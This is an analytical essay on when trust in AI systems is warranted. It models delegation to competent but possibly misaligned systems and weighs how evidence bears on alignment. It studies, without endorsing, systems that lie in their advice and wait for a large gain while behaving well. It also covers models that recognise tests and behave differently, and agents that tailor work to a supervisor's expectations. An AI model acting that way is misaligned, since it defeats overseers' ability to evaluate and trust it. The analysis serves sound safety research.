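One way to treat conditions differently is to weight them, as in the formula Stanton and Jensen (2021) proposed in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*. NIST published the report as a draft and withdrew it in January 2023. The formula describes how trustworthy a system seems to its user, which doesn't establish that trust is warranted, but it shows how a weighted sum behaves.

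The user rates how much each of nine characteristics matters for the task. Dividing each rating by the total of all nine gives a weight, which the draft calls pertinence. The user also judges whether the system's measured value for each characteristic is good enough, given the risk of the task on a scale from 1 to 10. The draft calls this sufficiency. The system's perceived technical trustworthiness is then

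sum over the nine characteristics of (pertinence × sufficiency), where sufficiency = measured value ÷ risk.

In the draft's main example, a doctor uses a diagnostic system in a critical care unit. She gives explainability, safety and accountability 10 points each, and accuracy, reliability and resiliency 9 each. Objectivity and security get 3 each, and privacy gets 2. Accuracy has 9 of the 65 points, or about 14% of the weight. The system is 90% accurate and the risk is 10, so the sufficiency of its accuracy is 0.09.

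The system scores 0% for accountability, even though the doctor considers no other characteristic more important. Stanton and Jensen do not add up the nine terms, but the total is about 0.074. With perfect accountability it would be about 0.089, so the zero score lowers the total by only about a sixth. The draft calls all nine characteristics necessary for trust, but under its formula the other eight can make up for the missing one.

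The formula then multiplies this total by a score for the user's experience of the system and another for her general readiness to trust AI. Stanton and Jensen offer the multiplication only as an illustration, but it has the odd result that a sufficiently unpleasant interface could reduce trust to zero while a complete lack of accountability could not.

Dividing by risk doesn't solve this problem. The draft's second example, a music recommender with a risk of only 2, is also 90% accurate but scores 0% for objectivity, accountability and privacy. Its total is about 0.29, nearly four times that of the medical system. Demanding less of a music recommender is sensible, but for any one task the formula divides all nine terms by the same number, so higher stakes never make it harder for accuracy to offset a lack of accountability. To make it harder, a rule would need a threshold for accountability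 that rose with the stakes.

Choosing weights or thresholds sensibly requires a model of what happens to people who rely on the system. Two simple models lead to opposite conclusions about whether competence can make up for misalignment.

### When accuracy makes up for bias

A doctor has to choose the dose of a drug, and the harm from a wrong dose equals the square of the error in milligrams. When she decides alone, her errors average zero and have variance σ². A program has better information, so its random errors have a smaller variance, s². But its doses average b milligrams too high because its developer sells the drug.

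If the program's random error in a given case is e, its total error is b + e, and the cost is

(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e².

The middle term averages zero because e does. The average cost of delegating is therefore b² + s², and the doctor should delegate if

b² + s² < σ².

Suppose her own errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10 mg, so her mean squared error is 100 mg² when she decides alone. If the program has a bias of 6 mg and random errors with a standard deviation of 4 mg, its mean squared error is 36 + 16 = 52 mg². The program is worth using despite its bias, and better information would strengthen the case for using it.

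Even here, competence can offset only a limited amount of bias. If the bias were 12 mg, the average squared error from delegating would be at least 144, even if the program made no random errors. The doctor should never delegate to a program whose bias is larger than the standard deviation of her own errors.

This trade-off comes from economics. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating a decision to a better-informed agent with asking the agent for advice. He shows that delegating is better as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty of the person in charge. The doctor could do better still by asking for advice and subtracting the bias if the bias were fixed and she knew what it was. But an agent that expects her to subtract 6 mg can add another 6 mg first, which makes its advice hard to interpret.

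Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. People want human vetoes over AI mainly in case the conflict is extreme, so this finding is only a weak argument against them.

The dosing model assumes that the program's preferred dose is close to the doctor's and rises and falls with the patient's needs, and that the program's bias doesn't grow as its information improves. These assumptions fit an assistant that slightly favours certain hotels reasonably well, but they exclude any system that would use better information to do more damage.

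### When competence multiplies harm

The second model covers such systems. Let a be the probability that a system is aligned and c its competence. If it is aligned, it does good worth cG, and if it is misaligned, it does harm worth cH. Its expected value is

c[aG − (1 − a)H],

which is positive only if

a > H/(G + H).

This threshold has the same form as the one for recoverable losses in the discussion of recourse, which works by reducing H.

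Suppose G is 1 and H is 9, so the threshold is 0.9. If the system has an 80% chance of being aligned, its expected value is c(0.8 − 1.8), or −c, and doubling its competence doubles the expected loss. At 95%, the expected value is 0.5c, and doubling its competence doubles the expected gain. Greater competence therefore can't make up for doubts about alignment when the chance of alignment is below the threshold.

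This model therefore supports requiring a minimum level of alignment, however well a system meets the other conditions, with the minimum depending on the stakes. It also shows why multiplying scores between 0 and 1 can mislead. The product can't be negative, so the lowest possible score represents a capable system with the wrong aims as merely useless, when it may do serious harm.

Explicable reasoning does not appear in the formula. It matters only if it helps people judge *a*, or catch mistakes and so reduce the harm. If they can do both in other ways, a low score for explicable reasoning makes no difference.

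The model assumes that competence increases good and harm in the same proportion, which need not be true. Suppose people could limit a system's capacity for harm separately from its capacity for good. With the figures above and an 80% chance of alignment, the expected value would be

0.8 × capacity for good − 1.8 × capacity for harm.

This is positive if the capacity for harm is less than 4/9 of the capacity for good. Restrictions that removed more than 5/9 of the possible harm and none of the benefit would make the system worth using, even though it would be no more likely to be aligned.

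### Delegating everything and delegating one task

Both of these models concern a single kind of decision. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) examines what is needed to delegate decisions of any kind. It considers the accuracy of an agent's beliefs, the alignment of its values, and its reach, meaning the problems and options it can access.

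They begin with an agent that has the same values as the person who might rely on it. She totally trusts the agent if finding out that its estimate of some quantity X is t or higher would always make her own estimate t or higher too:

E[X | the agent's estimate of X is t or higher] ≥ t.

This must hold for every quantity and every t. For example, if she learns that a forecasting program gives rain at least a 90% chance, she must also give rain at least a 90% chance. She should be willing to delegate every possible decision to the agent if and only if she totally trusts it (Herrmann and colleagues' Theorem 3.2, which Dorst and co-authors proved in 2021).

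The program can be a much better forecaster than she is on average and still make some decisions worse than she would. Suppose it rains on only 70% of the days when the program gives a 90% chance of rain. If someone sells tickets for 80 cents that pay $1 if it rains, the program will buy one whenever it forecasts a 90% chance, and lose 10 cents per ticket on average. If she would have refused these tickets, she should not delegate this decision.

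Theorem 3.4 allows the agent's values to differ from hers. If she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the agent believes and values, the agent must prefer it too. This must hold for every pair of options and every combination of beliefs and values she thinks the agent might have. It also follows that whenever the agent considers one event more likely than another, she must consider it at least as likely. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment.

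The proof turns any disagreement into a decision that she should not delegate. Suppose that if the agent has a particular combination of beliefs and values, she would prefer option A but the agent would choose B. One can then construct two new options that match A and B if the agent has that combination, and are identical to each other otherwise. If she delegates the choice between them, she loses when the agent has that combination and gains nothing when it doesn't.

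This construction requires options that someone can combine freely in this way. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that it might choose either of two options it likes equally, and that she prefers some guaranteed outcome to another.

When only some decisions are available, she can tolerate more disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain and will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. The agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. She thinks the agent is so underconfident that rain is certain if its estimate is 60% and impossible if its estimate is 40%.

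She should let the agent decide whether to buy, whatever the price. At 50 cents, it buys the ticket only when it is going to rain. At 90 cents, it never buys, but she wouldn't have bought at that price either. She still disagrees with the agent, because if she learned that it had said 60%, she would pay 90 cents and it would not. This disagreement costs her nothing because nobody offers her a ticket that is valid only if the agent says 60%.

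That is a disagreement about beliefs, but the same can be true of values. The financial adviser discussed earlier is no better aligned with his client when he chooses between two funds that pay him the same fee, but she can leave that choice to him because his misalignment doesn't affect it.

Theorem 3.4 concerns a very cautious kind of universal delegation, in which a person must be willing to delegate each decision considered on its own. Someone who hands over all her affairs at once might accept losses on some decisions in exchange for larger gains on others. Herrmann and colleagues allow for this when they consider a person who delegates before she knows which decisions will arise. She compares average results, so an agent's accuracy or reach can make up for some misalignment. Whether delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment therefore depends on whether she insists on not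 losing on any decision or only on doing better overall.

Reach matters because an agent may have better options than the person delegating to it. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can open any of three boxes, and Bob can open the same three plus two better ones. They have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff isn't negative. If each is equally likely to face any of the boxes within reach, Alice gets about 0.67 per box on average and Bob gets 1.9, so she should delegate to Bob even if he keeps up to about 1.2 per box.

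Reach can even make up for hostility. If every option open to Bob is better for Alice than anything she could get alone, she should delegate even if he is trying to hurt her. But reach may also give him worse options than any she would have faced alone, which is the problem in the second simple model. For example, an agent with access to her bank account can pay her bills, but it can also empty the account.

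The theory assumes that the person and the agent have stable preferences and maximise expected utility. Herrmann and colleagues accept that AI systems based on neural networks often don't fit this description, but argue that opaque and inconsistent systems would be even harder to delegate to safely. Their method for comparing average results also covers only choices between accepting and rejecting a gamble.

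### How far to believe an adviser that may be hostile

People can also use an AI system's advice without handing over the decision. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study someone who combines her own information with a report from an adviser. She knows the probability *a* that the adviser is aligned, in which case it honestly reports how likely it thinks each possible state of the world is. A misaligned adviser can report anything. She chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, so she plans for the most damaging reports a misaligned adviser could send. She does this because she can't rule out any form of misalignment, not because she expects hostility.

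The main result is that the decision-maker's best policy always uses a trust region, which is a set of reports that she takes at face value. When a report falls outside the region, she acts as if the adviser had sent its "closest safe interpretation", the closest report on the region's boundary. The distance used to find that report depends on how much worse off a wrong belief would leave her.

Dworczak and Smolin apply this to a doctor who is deciding whether to order more tests for a patient. In the simplest version, missing an illness and testing a healthy patient are equally bad, and the patient is initially as likely to be ill as not. The doctor and the AI system have independent evidence, and before seeing it, each is equally likely to end up with any level of confidence from 0 to 100%. The doctor should then trust reports between a lower limit m and an upper limit 1 − m. If a is at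 most one half, she should ignore the system. Otherwise,

m = [√((1 − a)(1 + 2a)) − (1 − a)] / 2a.

If the system has a 75% chance of being aligned, the trust region runs from about 36% to 64%. At 90%, it runs from about 24% to 76%, and at 99%, from about 8% to 92%. So even if the doctor is 99% sure that the system is aligned, she should treat a report that the patient is certainly ill as a report of about a 92% chance of illness.

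Suppose the doctor's own evidence suggests a 30% chance of illness and the system reports 95%. If she takes the report at face value, the combined chance is 89%, so she should order the tests. If she is only 75% sure that the system is aligned, she should treat its report as 64%. The combined chance then falls to 43%, and she should not order them. If she is 90% sure, the combined chance is 58%, so she should order the tests.

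The policy discounts confident reports because a misaligned system could do the most damage with them. But a very accurate system would also be most useful when its reports are confident. Doubts about alignment therefore limit how much the doctor can gain from the system's accuracy, even when they don't make the system useless.

The probability of alignment needed for advice to be useful depends partly on the number of possible states. With two states, the threshold is exactly one half. For example, if an adviser knows which of two doors hides a prize but names the wrong door half the time, his advice is useless. If the probability that he is aligned is below one half, he can lie just often enough when misaligned to keep his advice useless.

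Advice is harder to make worthless when there are ten doors. If the adviser has a 20% chance of being aligned, the door he names hides the prize at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states, the threshold for useful advice is between 1/N and 1/2, and can equal 1/N. In one symmetrical example, though, it stays at 1/2 however many states there are.

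These low thresholds also depend on having a rich set of actions to choose from. If there are only two actions and the user has no information of her own, she should generally follow all of the adviser's recommendations or none. Let G be the average gain from taking the riskier action whenever the adviser's information favours it, and L the average loss from taking it whenever his information counts against it. The threshold is then

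max(L, G) / (L + G).

When the potential losses exceed the gains, this threshold is L/(L + G), as in the second simple model. But it has different implications for competence. Suppose a bank would lose $8 million by approving every loan application in a pile, so without advice it would reject them all. A program can divide the pile into applicants who would together earn the bank $1 million and applicants who would together lose it $9 million. An aligned program would recommend the first group, while a misaligned one might recommend the second. The bank should therefore follow the program's advice only if the program is more than 90% likely to be aligned.

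A better-informed program identifies some good applicants the first program had put in the bad group. The good group would then earn the bank $2 million. The bad group would lose it $10 million, because approving everyone still loses $8 million. If the better program has an 80% chance of being aligned, following it loses the bank $0.4 million on average, compared with $1 million for the first program. The threshold also falls from 90% to about 83%.

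Doubling competence in the second simple model doubled the expected loss, but here better information more than halves it. The extra information adds the same amount to the possible gain and the possible loss, so it helps whenever the program is more likely than not to be aligned. In the simple model, competence multiplies both, and the loss starts out larger. This suggests distinguishing two kinds of competence. Knowing more about the same decisions can partly make up for doubts about a program's alignment, but being able to do more, such as move larger sums of money, can't do so until the probability of alignment passes the higher threshold.

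Dworczak and Smolin assume that the user knows the probability that the adviser is aligned and how informative an aligned adviser's reports would be. Estimating that probability is difficult. Their model also assumes that the user makes the final decision, so it doesn't apply to agents that act without her approval.

### Limiting what a misaligned system can use

When a system makes the decisions itself, people can still limit what it knows and how often it acts. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, illustrate the danger with a treatment that works for 40% of patients and fails for the other 60%. Each success is worth 1 and each failure −1, so treating nobody is best without further information. An AI system receives one more fact about each patient, which divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. It reports how likely the treatment is to work in each group, and the designer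 treats the groups that seem likely to benefit.

In the best case, the 40% group contains exactly the patients who would benefit, the system reports this, and the average payoff is 0.4. In the worst case, the groups are the same, but the system falsely reports that the treatment works for two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. The designer can't detect the falsehood because two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the known overall success rate. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and the average payoff is −0.6.

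In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) let the designer set the share of patients treated, while the system chooses which patients those are. If the share is 40%, the worst payoff improves from −0.6 to −0.4. But as long as the designer doesn't restrict the system's information, each unit of possible gain still comes with one unit of possible loss, so treating fewer patients can't make the system less dangerous without also making it less useful.

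Restricting the information can improve this trade-off. In the revised paper's main example, the treatment works for 4/9 of patients, and the designer weights the worst case at 5/8 and the best case at 3/8. If information is unrestricted and 4/9 of patients are treated, the payoff is 4/9 in the best case and −4/9 in the worst. The weighted value is −1/9, so the designer would do better to treat nobody.

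Now suppose the designer gives the system only information that can't identify any group of patients with less than a one-in-three chance of benefiting, and has it treat 1/6 of the patients. In the best case, all the treated patients benefit, and the payoff is 1/6. In the worst case, a third of them benefit and two thirds don't, for a payoff of −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss instead of equal to it, and the weighted value is now 1/36, so using the system is worthwhile.

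The restriction works because it affects a misaligned system much more than an aligned one. The system can still identify patients who are certain to benefit from treatment, but no longer those who are certain not to. Fudenberg and Liang show that this one-sided restriction is best when a treatment is more likely to fail than to work and the designer is cautious, but not so cautious as to reject the system. When the treatment is more likely to work, the designer should instead limit information that identifies the patients who would benefit most, since a misaligned system could deny them treatment.

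They also work out which patients to delegate first. In another example, the treatment works for 4/9 of patients aged 18 to 39, 70% of those aged 40 to 75, and 10% of those over 75. As the designer becomes more cautious, they should stop relying on the system for the oldest group first, then the middle group, and finally the youngest. The order depends on how close each group's success rate is to one half, because restrictions on information protect patients best when it is close. In the oldest group, no restriction can guarantee that the patients the system picks have more than a 10% chance of benefiting.

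The designer has to know each group's success rate and be able to check how many patients the system treats. The weights are not quite probabilities of alignment, because Fudenberg and Liang's worst case combines a hostile system with the facts about patients that give it the most scope to do harm. A hostile system might do less damage than that, so a designer who is 60% sure of alignment need not give the worst case a weight of 40%.

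### Systems that may be biased or hostile

Fudenberg and Liang's system is either fully aligned or fully hostile, and they leave partial alignment to future work. Combining the two simple models gives a rough idea of how it might matter. Suppose the dosing program probably has only its bias of 6 mg and its random errors of 4 mg, for an average cost of 52. But it might be hostile and choose doses that are wrong by 30 mg, at a cost of 900. If a is the probability that it is merely biased, the doctor should delegate when

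52a + 900(1 − a) < 100,

which requires a to be above about 94%.

Removing all the random errors would lower this threshold only to about 93%, because most of the expected harm comes from the small chance of hostility. If the same improvement also helped a hostile program get away with errors of 40 mg, the threshold would rise to about 96%. Trusting the more competent program would then require stronger evidence about its aims than trusting the less competent one.

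Suppose instead that a pharmacist catches every error above 15 mg, so no larger error gets through, even from a hostile program. If we ignore the few honest mistakes she would also catch, the threshold for the original program falls to about 72%.

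## When evidence for one condition counts as evidence for another

In the dosing example, a pharmacist who caught large errors made it sensible to use a program whose aims were in doubt. Her checks limited the harm the program could do if it was misaligned, but they didn't show that it was aligned. Evidence of alignment can make misalignment less likely without changing how much harm a misaligned program could do.

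Saying that one condition makes up for the lack of another is easy to confuse with saying that one is evidence for the other. Suppose a hospital manager says, "This program has been right about 10,000 patients, so we don't need to worry about its aims." She might mean that such an accurate program is worth using even if its aims are bad. She would then be claiming that competence offsets a lack of alignment, and we can use models like those in the previous section to check whether she is right. Or she might mean that the program's accuracy shows its aims are good. In that case she still requires alignment, but thinks evidence of competence is enough to establish it.

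Warranted trust doesn't require alignment if competence can make up for misalignment. It may still require alignment if evidence of competence can establish that a system is aligned, but evaluators then don't need a separate test for alignment. An evaluator can therefore require every condition without testing each one separately.

### Likelihood ratios

Whether a piece of evidence E bears on alignment depends on its likelihood ratio,

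P(E | the system is aligned) ÷ P(E | the system is misaligned).

The odds of alignment after seeing E are the odds before seeing it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

An exam score usually has a ratio close to 1. Suppose a medical assistant scores 95% on a licensing exam. A misaligned assistant can know just as much medicine as an aligned one, so it is about as likely to get this score. A score of 99% would be better evidence of competence but no better evidence of alignment. Shen notes more generally that a model's performance on one task can have little bearing on another. For example, a low average error doesn't show that a model is fair.

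A long record of good choices is evidence that a system is aligned if a misaligned system would have had a reason to harm its user. Suppose a financial assistant has had 30 opportunities to earn its developer a commission by recommending a worse fund, and has taken none of them. If an aligned assistant would never take such an opportunity and a misaligned one would take each with 10% probability, the probability of this record is 1 for an aligned assistant and 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, for a misaligned one. The likelihood ratio is about 24, which would raise a 50% probability of alignment to 96%. Thirty good recommendations between funds that paid the same commission would have a likelihood ratio of about 1, because a misaligned assistant would have had no reason to choose differently.

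Evidence of competence, such as the exam, can still make a clean record much more informative about alignment, even if it shows nothing about alignment by itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the assistant is too weak to recognise an opportunity to profit. A misaligned assistant would then have about a 52% chance of a clean record, and the likelihood ratio would be only 1.9. An exam showing that the assistant can recognise these opportunities would restore the ratio to 24.

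An exam can't help identify a misaligned system that passes up small gains while it waits for a large one. If half of misaligned systems would behave this way, a good record could never be more than twice as likely to come from an aligned system as from a misaligned one, however long the record. A system that can recognise tests raises a similar problem, because it might behave well only when tested.

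Evidence of recourse can also be evidence of competence. Suppose 80% of developers with reliable products would promise full compensation for errors, but only 20% of those with unreliable products would, because they would have to pay out more often. The promise then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of reliability. It also offsets a lack of competence by reducing what the user stands to lose. The promise is weaker evidence if the developer could go bankrupt before paying, since it would then cost the developer little.

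### Goldman's five sources

Most users have to judge a system without being experts in what it does. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a similar problem: how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He discusses five sources of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give
- whether other experts agree with them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including their formal credentials
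- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best source. A novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers even if she couldn't judge them when they were given, because a question that only experts can answer today may be one that anyone can answer later. In 2000, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up.

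Track records work at least as well for the competence of AI systems, because evaluators can test a system on thousands of past cases with known outcomes. They work less well for alignment, because some harms never become obvious. A client can see that her fund did badly, but this doesn't show that her adviser was dishonest, because funds with honest advisers often do badly too.

Evidence about interests can also be used to assess AI developers. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A user can similarly ask who pays the developer of her assistant. But she cannot tell from the developer's accounts whether training has accidentally given the assistant the wrong aims.

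Credentials are less reliable evidence of ability for AI systems than for people. A doctor's licence is good evidence partly because people who know that much medicine usually have many other abilities too, such as noticing that a patient is confused. An AI system can pass a medical licensing exam without those abilities. Developers also use AI models to grade other models, which is a kind of third-party appraisal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that these judges overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

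Arguments are also weaker evidence of expertise when they come from AI. Goldman suggests that a novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't. He is more doubtful about speed and polish, because coached witnesses can acquire them without becoming experts. Language models produce polished arguments easily. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated a language model that was only sometimes helpful at 5.3 out of 7 for persuasiveness, and consistently helpful human advisers at 4.5. They rated that model lower for reliability (4.0) than a consistently helpful model (5.4), so they at least partly noticed its inconsistency.

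Explanations can falsely reassure people. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes a study in which people were better at telling good answers from bad ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. A persuasive explanation that nobody can check has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning it is about as likely to accompany a bad answer as a good one.

### When models agree

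Goldman's remaining source, agreement, is tempting to use for AI because it costs little to ask several models the same question. He warns that numbers alone can mislead. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, they are exactly as reliable as he is, but their agreement adds nothing to his opinion. After one expert has given an answer, the value of a second expert's agreement depends on the ratio

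P(the second agrees | the first is right) ÷ P(the second agrees | the first is wrong).

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for someone who is 40% likely to follow the guru whether the guru is right or wrong.

Different AI models make some of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

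Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would agree with the first 80% of the time when the first was right and about 7% of the time when it was wrong (0.2 × 1/3), so agreement would be 12 times as likely when the first was right. Now suppose that when the first model is wrong, the second is also wrong 60% of the time, and that it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. The second model then agrees with 36% of the first model's mistakes. To be right 80% of the time overall, it must agree with 90% of the first model's correct answers, so agreement is only 2.5 times as likely when the first model is right.

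Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation),

which gives about 3.5 for ten judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored these shared errors.

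*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the paper measures error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome. An event nobody could have foreseen therefore makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, even if they worked independently.

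Agreement is still good evidence on some subjects. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) estimates that models from different developers share almost no errors that would limit a vote in mathematics, but share some in science. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that classified pupils' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions agreed with each other more than with the human consensus. Anyone using agreement as evidence therefore needs to find out how often the models are wrong together on that kind of question, by comparing their answers with known correct ones.

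### Arguments with two lines of support

Safety engineers have a similar problem when they combine different kinds of evidence. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) studies cases where two arguments, each with its own evidence and assumptions, support the same claim. For example, the claim might be that a safety system's software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One argument could rest on 4,603 test demands without a failure, which support the claim with 99% confidence if the tests represent real use. The other could rest on a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, which supports the claim if the specification correctly describes what the engineers wanted.

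In the simplest case, each of the two lines of evidence would prove the claim if its assumptions were true, so the claim can be false only if each line has at least one false assumption. If each line leaves 5% doubt and the two are independent, 0.25% doubt remains (0.05 × 0.05). But if both rely on an assumption that has a 3% chance of being false, about 3% remains, which is about twelve times as much. Adding more lines that rely on the same assumption can't bring the doubt below 3%.

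Two lines of support for trusting an AI assistant might be a clean record in trials and a study of its inner workings during those trials. The methods are very different, but both depend on the trials resembling real use.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think full independence is rarely believable. If engineers discover that their tests didn't represent real use, they should also become less confident in the specification, since the mistake suggests they don't understand the system well. Even physicists, who check each other's work all over the world, were overconfident for more than a century about how accurately they had measured constants such as the speed of light.

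A second line of evidence can still help a lot. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety argument that combines tests with a proof. In one case, each line leaves 12% doubt by itself, and the two together leave 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

They also found that a second line of evidence can lower confidence, even when it would have raised confidence by itself. In their example, an expert is initially 80% confident that the software is safe enough. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would raise it to 99.96%. But after seeing both, the expert should be only 96.7% confident, which is less than after seeing the tests alone.

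This happens because the proof is also evidence about the specification. In this example the software is very unlikely to be perfect, so it would seldom pass a proof against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that it would always pass against an incorrect one. A pass is therefore roughly a hundred times more likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the chance of a wrong specification from about 0.04% to nearly 4%. If the specification is wrong, the engineers probably also used a wrong standard to judge the tests, so the 10,006 successes may be only weak evidence that the software is reliable.

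Littlewood and Wright say that some of the numbers in this example may not be realistic, and they take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. But a similar effect could easily occur with AI. Suppose a model does well on one mathematics test and then gets full marks on another, even though the answer key for the second test is wrong on three questions. The model probably saw the answers in training, so an evaluator should become less confident in the first result too.

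### How one person's judgement reaches another

People who use AI often rely on someone else's assessment of it. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trustworthiness assessment model to describe how such assessments spread. In this model, nobody can observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues. Their inference is accurate only if relevant cues are available and they notice them and interpret them correctly. For example, test results on a suitable set of cases are a relevant cue, but a human-like voice is not, because a developer can give one to any system.

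Some cues about a system come from people who have already assessed it rather than from the system itself. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. For example, a developer tests a program and publishes its accuracy, a certification body uses that figure when it awards a label, a hospital buys the program because of the label, and a doctor trusts it because the hospital bought it. This saves the doctor from testing the program herself, but information can be lost or distorted at each step. Someone may lie, as Volkswagen did about its cars' emissions, or misjudge the system. Even an honest and accurate report may leave out what the next person needs.

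People also judge systems by different standards. Suppose a program classifies skin lesions correctly for 95% of patients with light skin and 80% of patients with dark skin. If four fifths of the test patients have light skin, its overall accuracy is 92%, and it earns a label that requires 90%. A patient with dark skin who also wants 90% accuracy will wrongly think the program meets her standard. The same can happen when two people both want a system to be "fair" but one means it should treat everyone equally and the other means it should reward people according to what they contribute.

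This chain can also make one piece of evidence look like several. The doctor may think that the developer, the certification body and the hospital have all vouched for the program. If the last two relied entirely on the developer's figures, their approval adds no independent evidence, just as the agreement of the guru's followers adds none.

Schlicker and colleagues offer their model as a theory and don't test it. Lumbroso describes a related problem in chains of AI agents that supervise one another. An agent that needs approval tends to check its work against what it expects its supervisor to accept rather than against the task, and the resulting errors build up unnoticed along the chain. He recommends recording a checkable reason for each important decision, including what would have changed it, so that those further along the chain don't have to trust everyone before them. His examples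 come mostly from his own projects, and he presents them as illustrations rather than evidence that the method works.

The certification body could do something similar by publishing the program's accuracy for each skin tone along with its label. The patient's doctor could then see that the program does not meet the standard that matters to her, even though the certifier used a different one.

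## What evidence remains when a system can recognise a test

Even a detailed and honest label describes only how a system behaved during testing, and that behaviour may reveal very little about the aims of a system that can recognise tests.

Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure that a system is aligned, then runs 1,000 tests and sees no misbehaviour. Assume that an aligned system would pass every test, and that a misaligned one would slip on a fraction q of them, independently each time. After the tests, the evaluator's belief that the system is aligned should be

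0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰).

The result depends almost entirely on q:

| How often a misaligned system would slip | Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests | Belief in alignment after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| On 1% of tests | 0.004% | Above 99.99% |
| On 0.1% of tests | 37% | About 96% |
| Never | 100% | 90% |

In the last row, the evaluator could run a million tests and learn nothing about alignment.

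A misaligned system can come close to the result in the last row without being perfectly careful. Suppose it slips on 1% of the tests it doesn't recognise and on none of those it does. If it recognises 90% of tests, it slips on 0.1% overall, and 1,000 clean tests raise the evaluator's belief to 96%. If it recognises 99%, the belief rises only to 91%, because the 1,000 tests provide about as much evidence as ten that it couldn't recognise.

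The evaluator doesn't know q either, and some misaligned systems, like the ones described earlier that wait for a large gain, may never slip in tests. To get above 99% by testing, she would have to be at least 91% sure beforehand that a misaligned system would sometimes slip, and she can't learn that from the clean tests.

A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. Suppose an aligned system makes a mistake that looks like misbehaviour on one test in 10,000, and a misaligned system visibly misbehaves on one in 100. A single failure on the first test would then lower an evaluator's belief that the system is aligned from 90% to about 8%.

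### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and co-authors measured it by showing models transcripts from tests and from real use and asking how likely each was to come from a test. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the people in the study scored 92%.

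This shows what a model can recognise when somebody asks, but not whether it thinks about tests while it is working. Sometimes a model writes that it suspects a test. Researchers also look for signs of the suspicion in a model's internal activity, and these are more common. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.)

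The figures are lower when counted by turn. The model showed internal signs of awareness without mentioning a test in 6.5% of turns, mentioned a test without showing internal signs in 0.8%, and did both in 0.3%. Someone who read only its output would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of either kind. The internal method seems to miss some too, since it picked up only about a quarter of the turns in which the model mentioned a test.

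Later cards describe similar or greater awareness of tests. In June 2026 Anthropic called the rate of awareness in Claude Mythos 5 significant and said the awareness was "not always verbalized". It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, uses a stricter standard, counting a transcript only if internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts met this standard, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different method, so it isn't comparable.

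Awareness of being tested is harmless if the model would have behaved the same way without it, a condition cheema calls evaluation invariance. He or she complains that the card doesn't estimate how much awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

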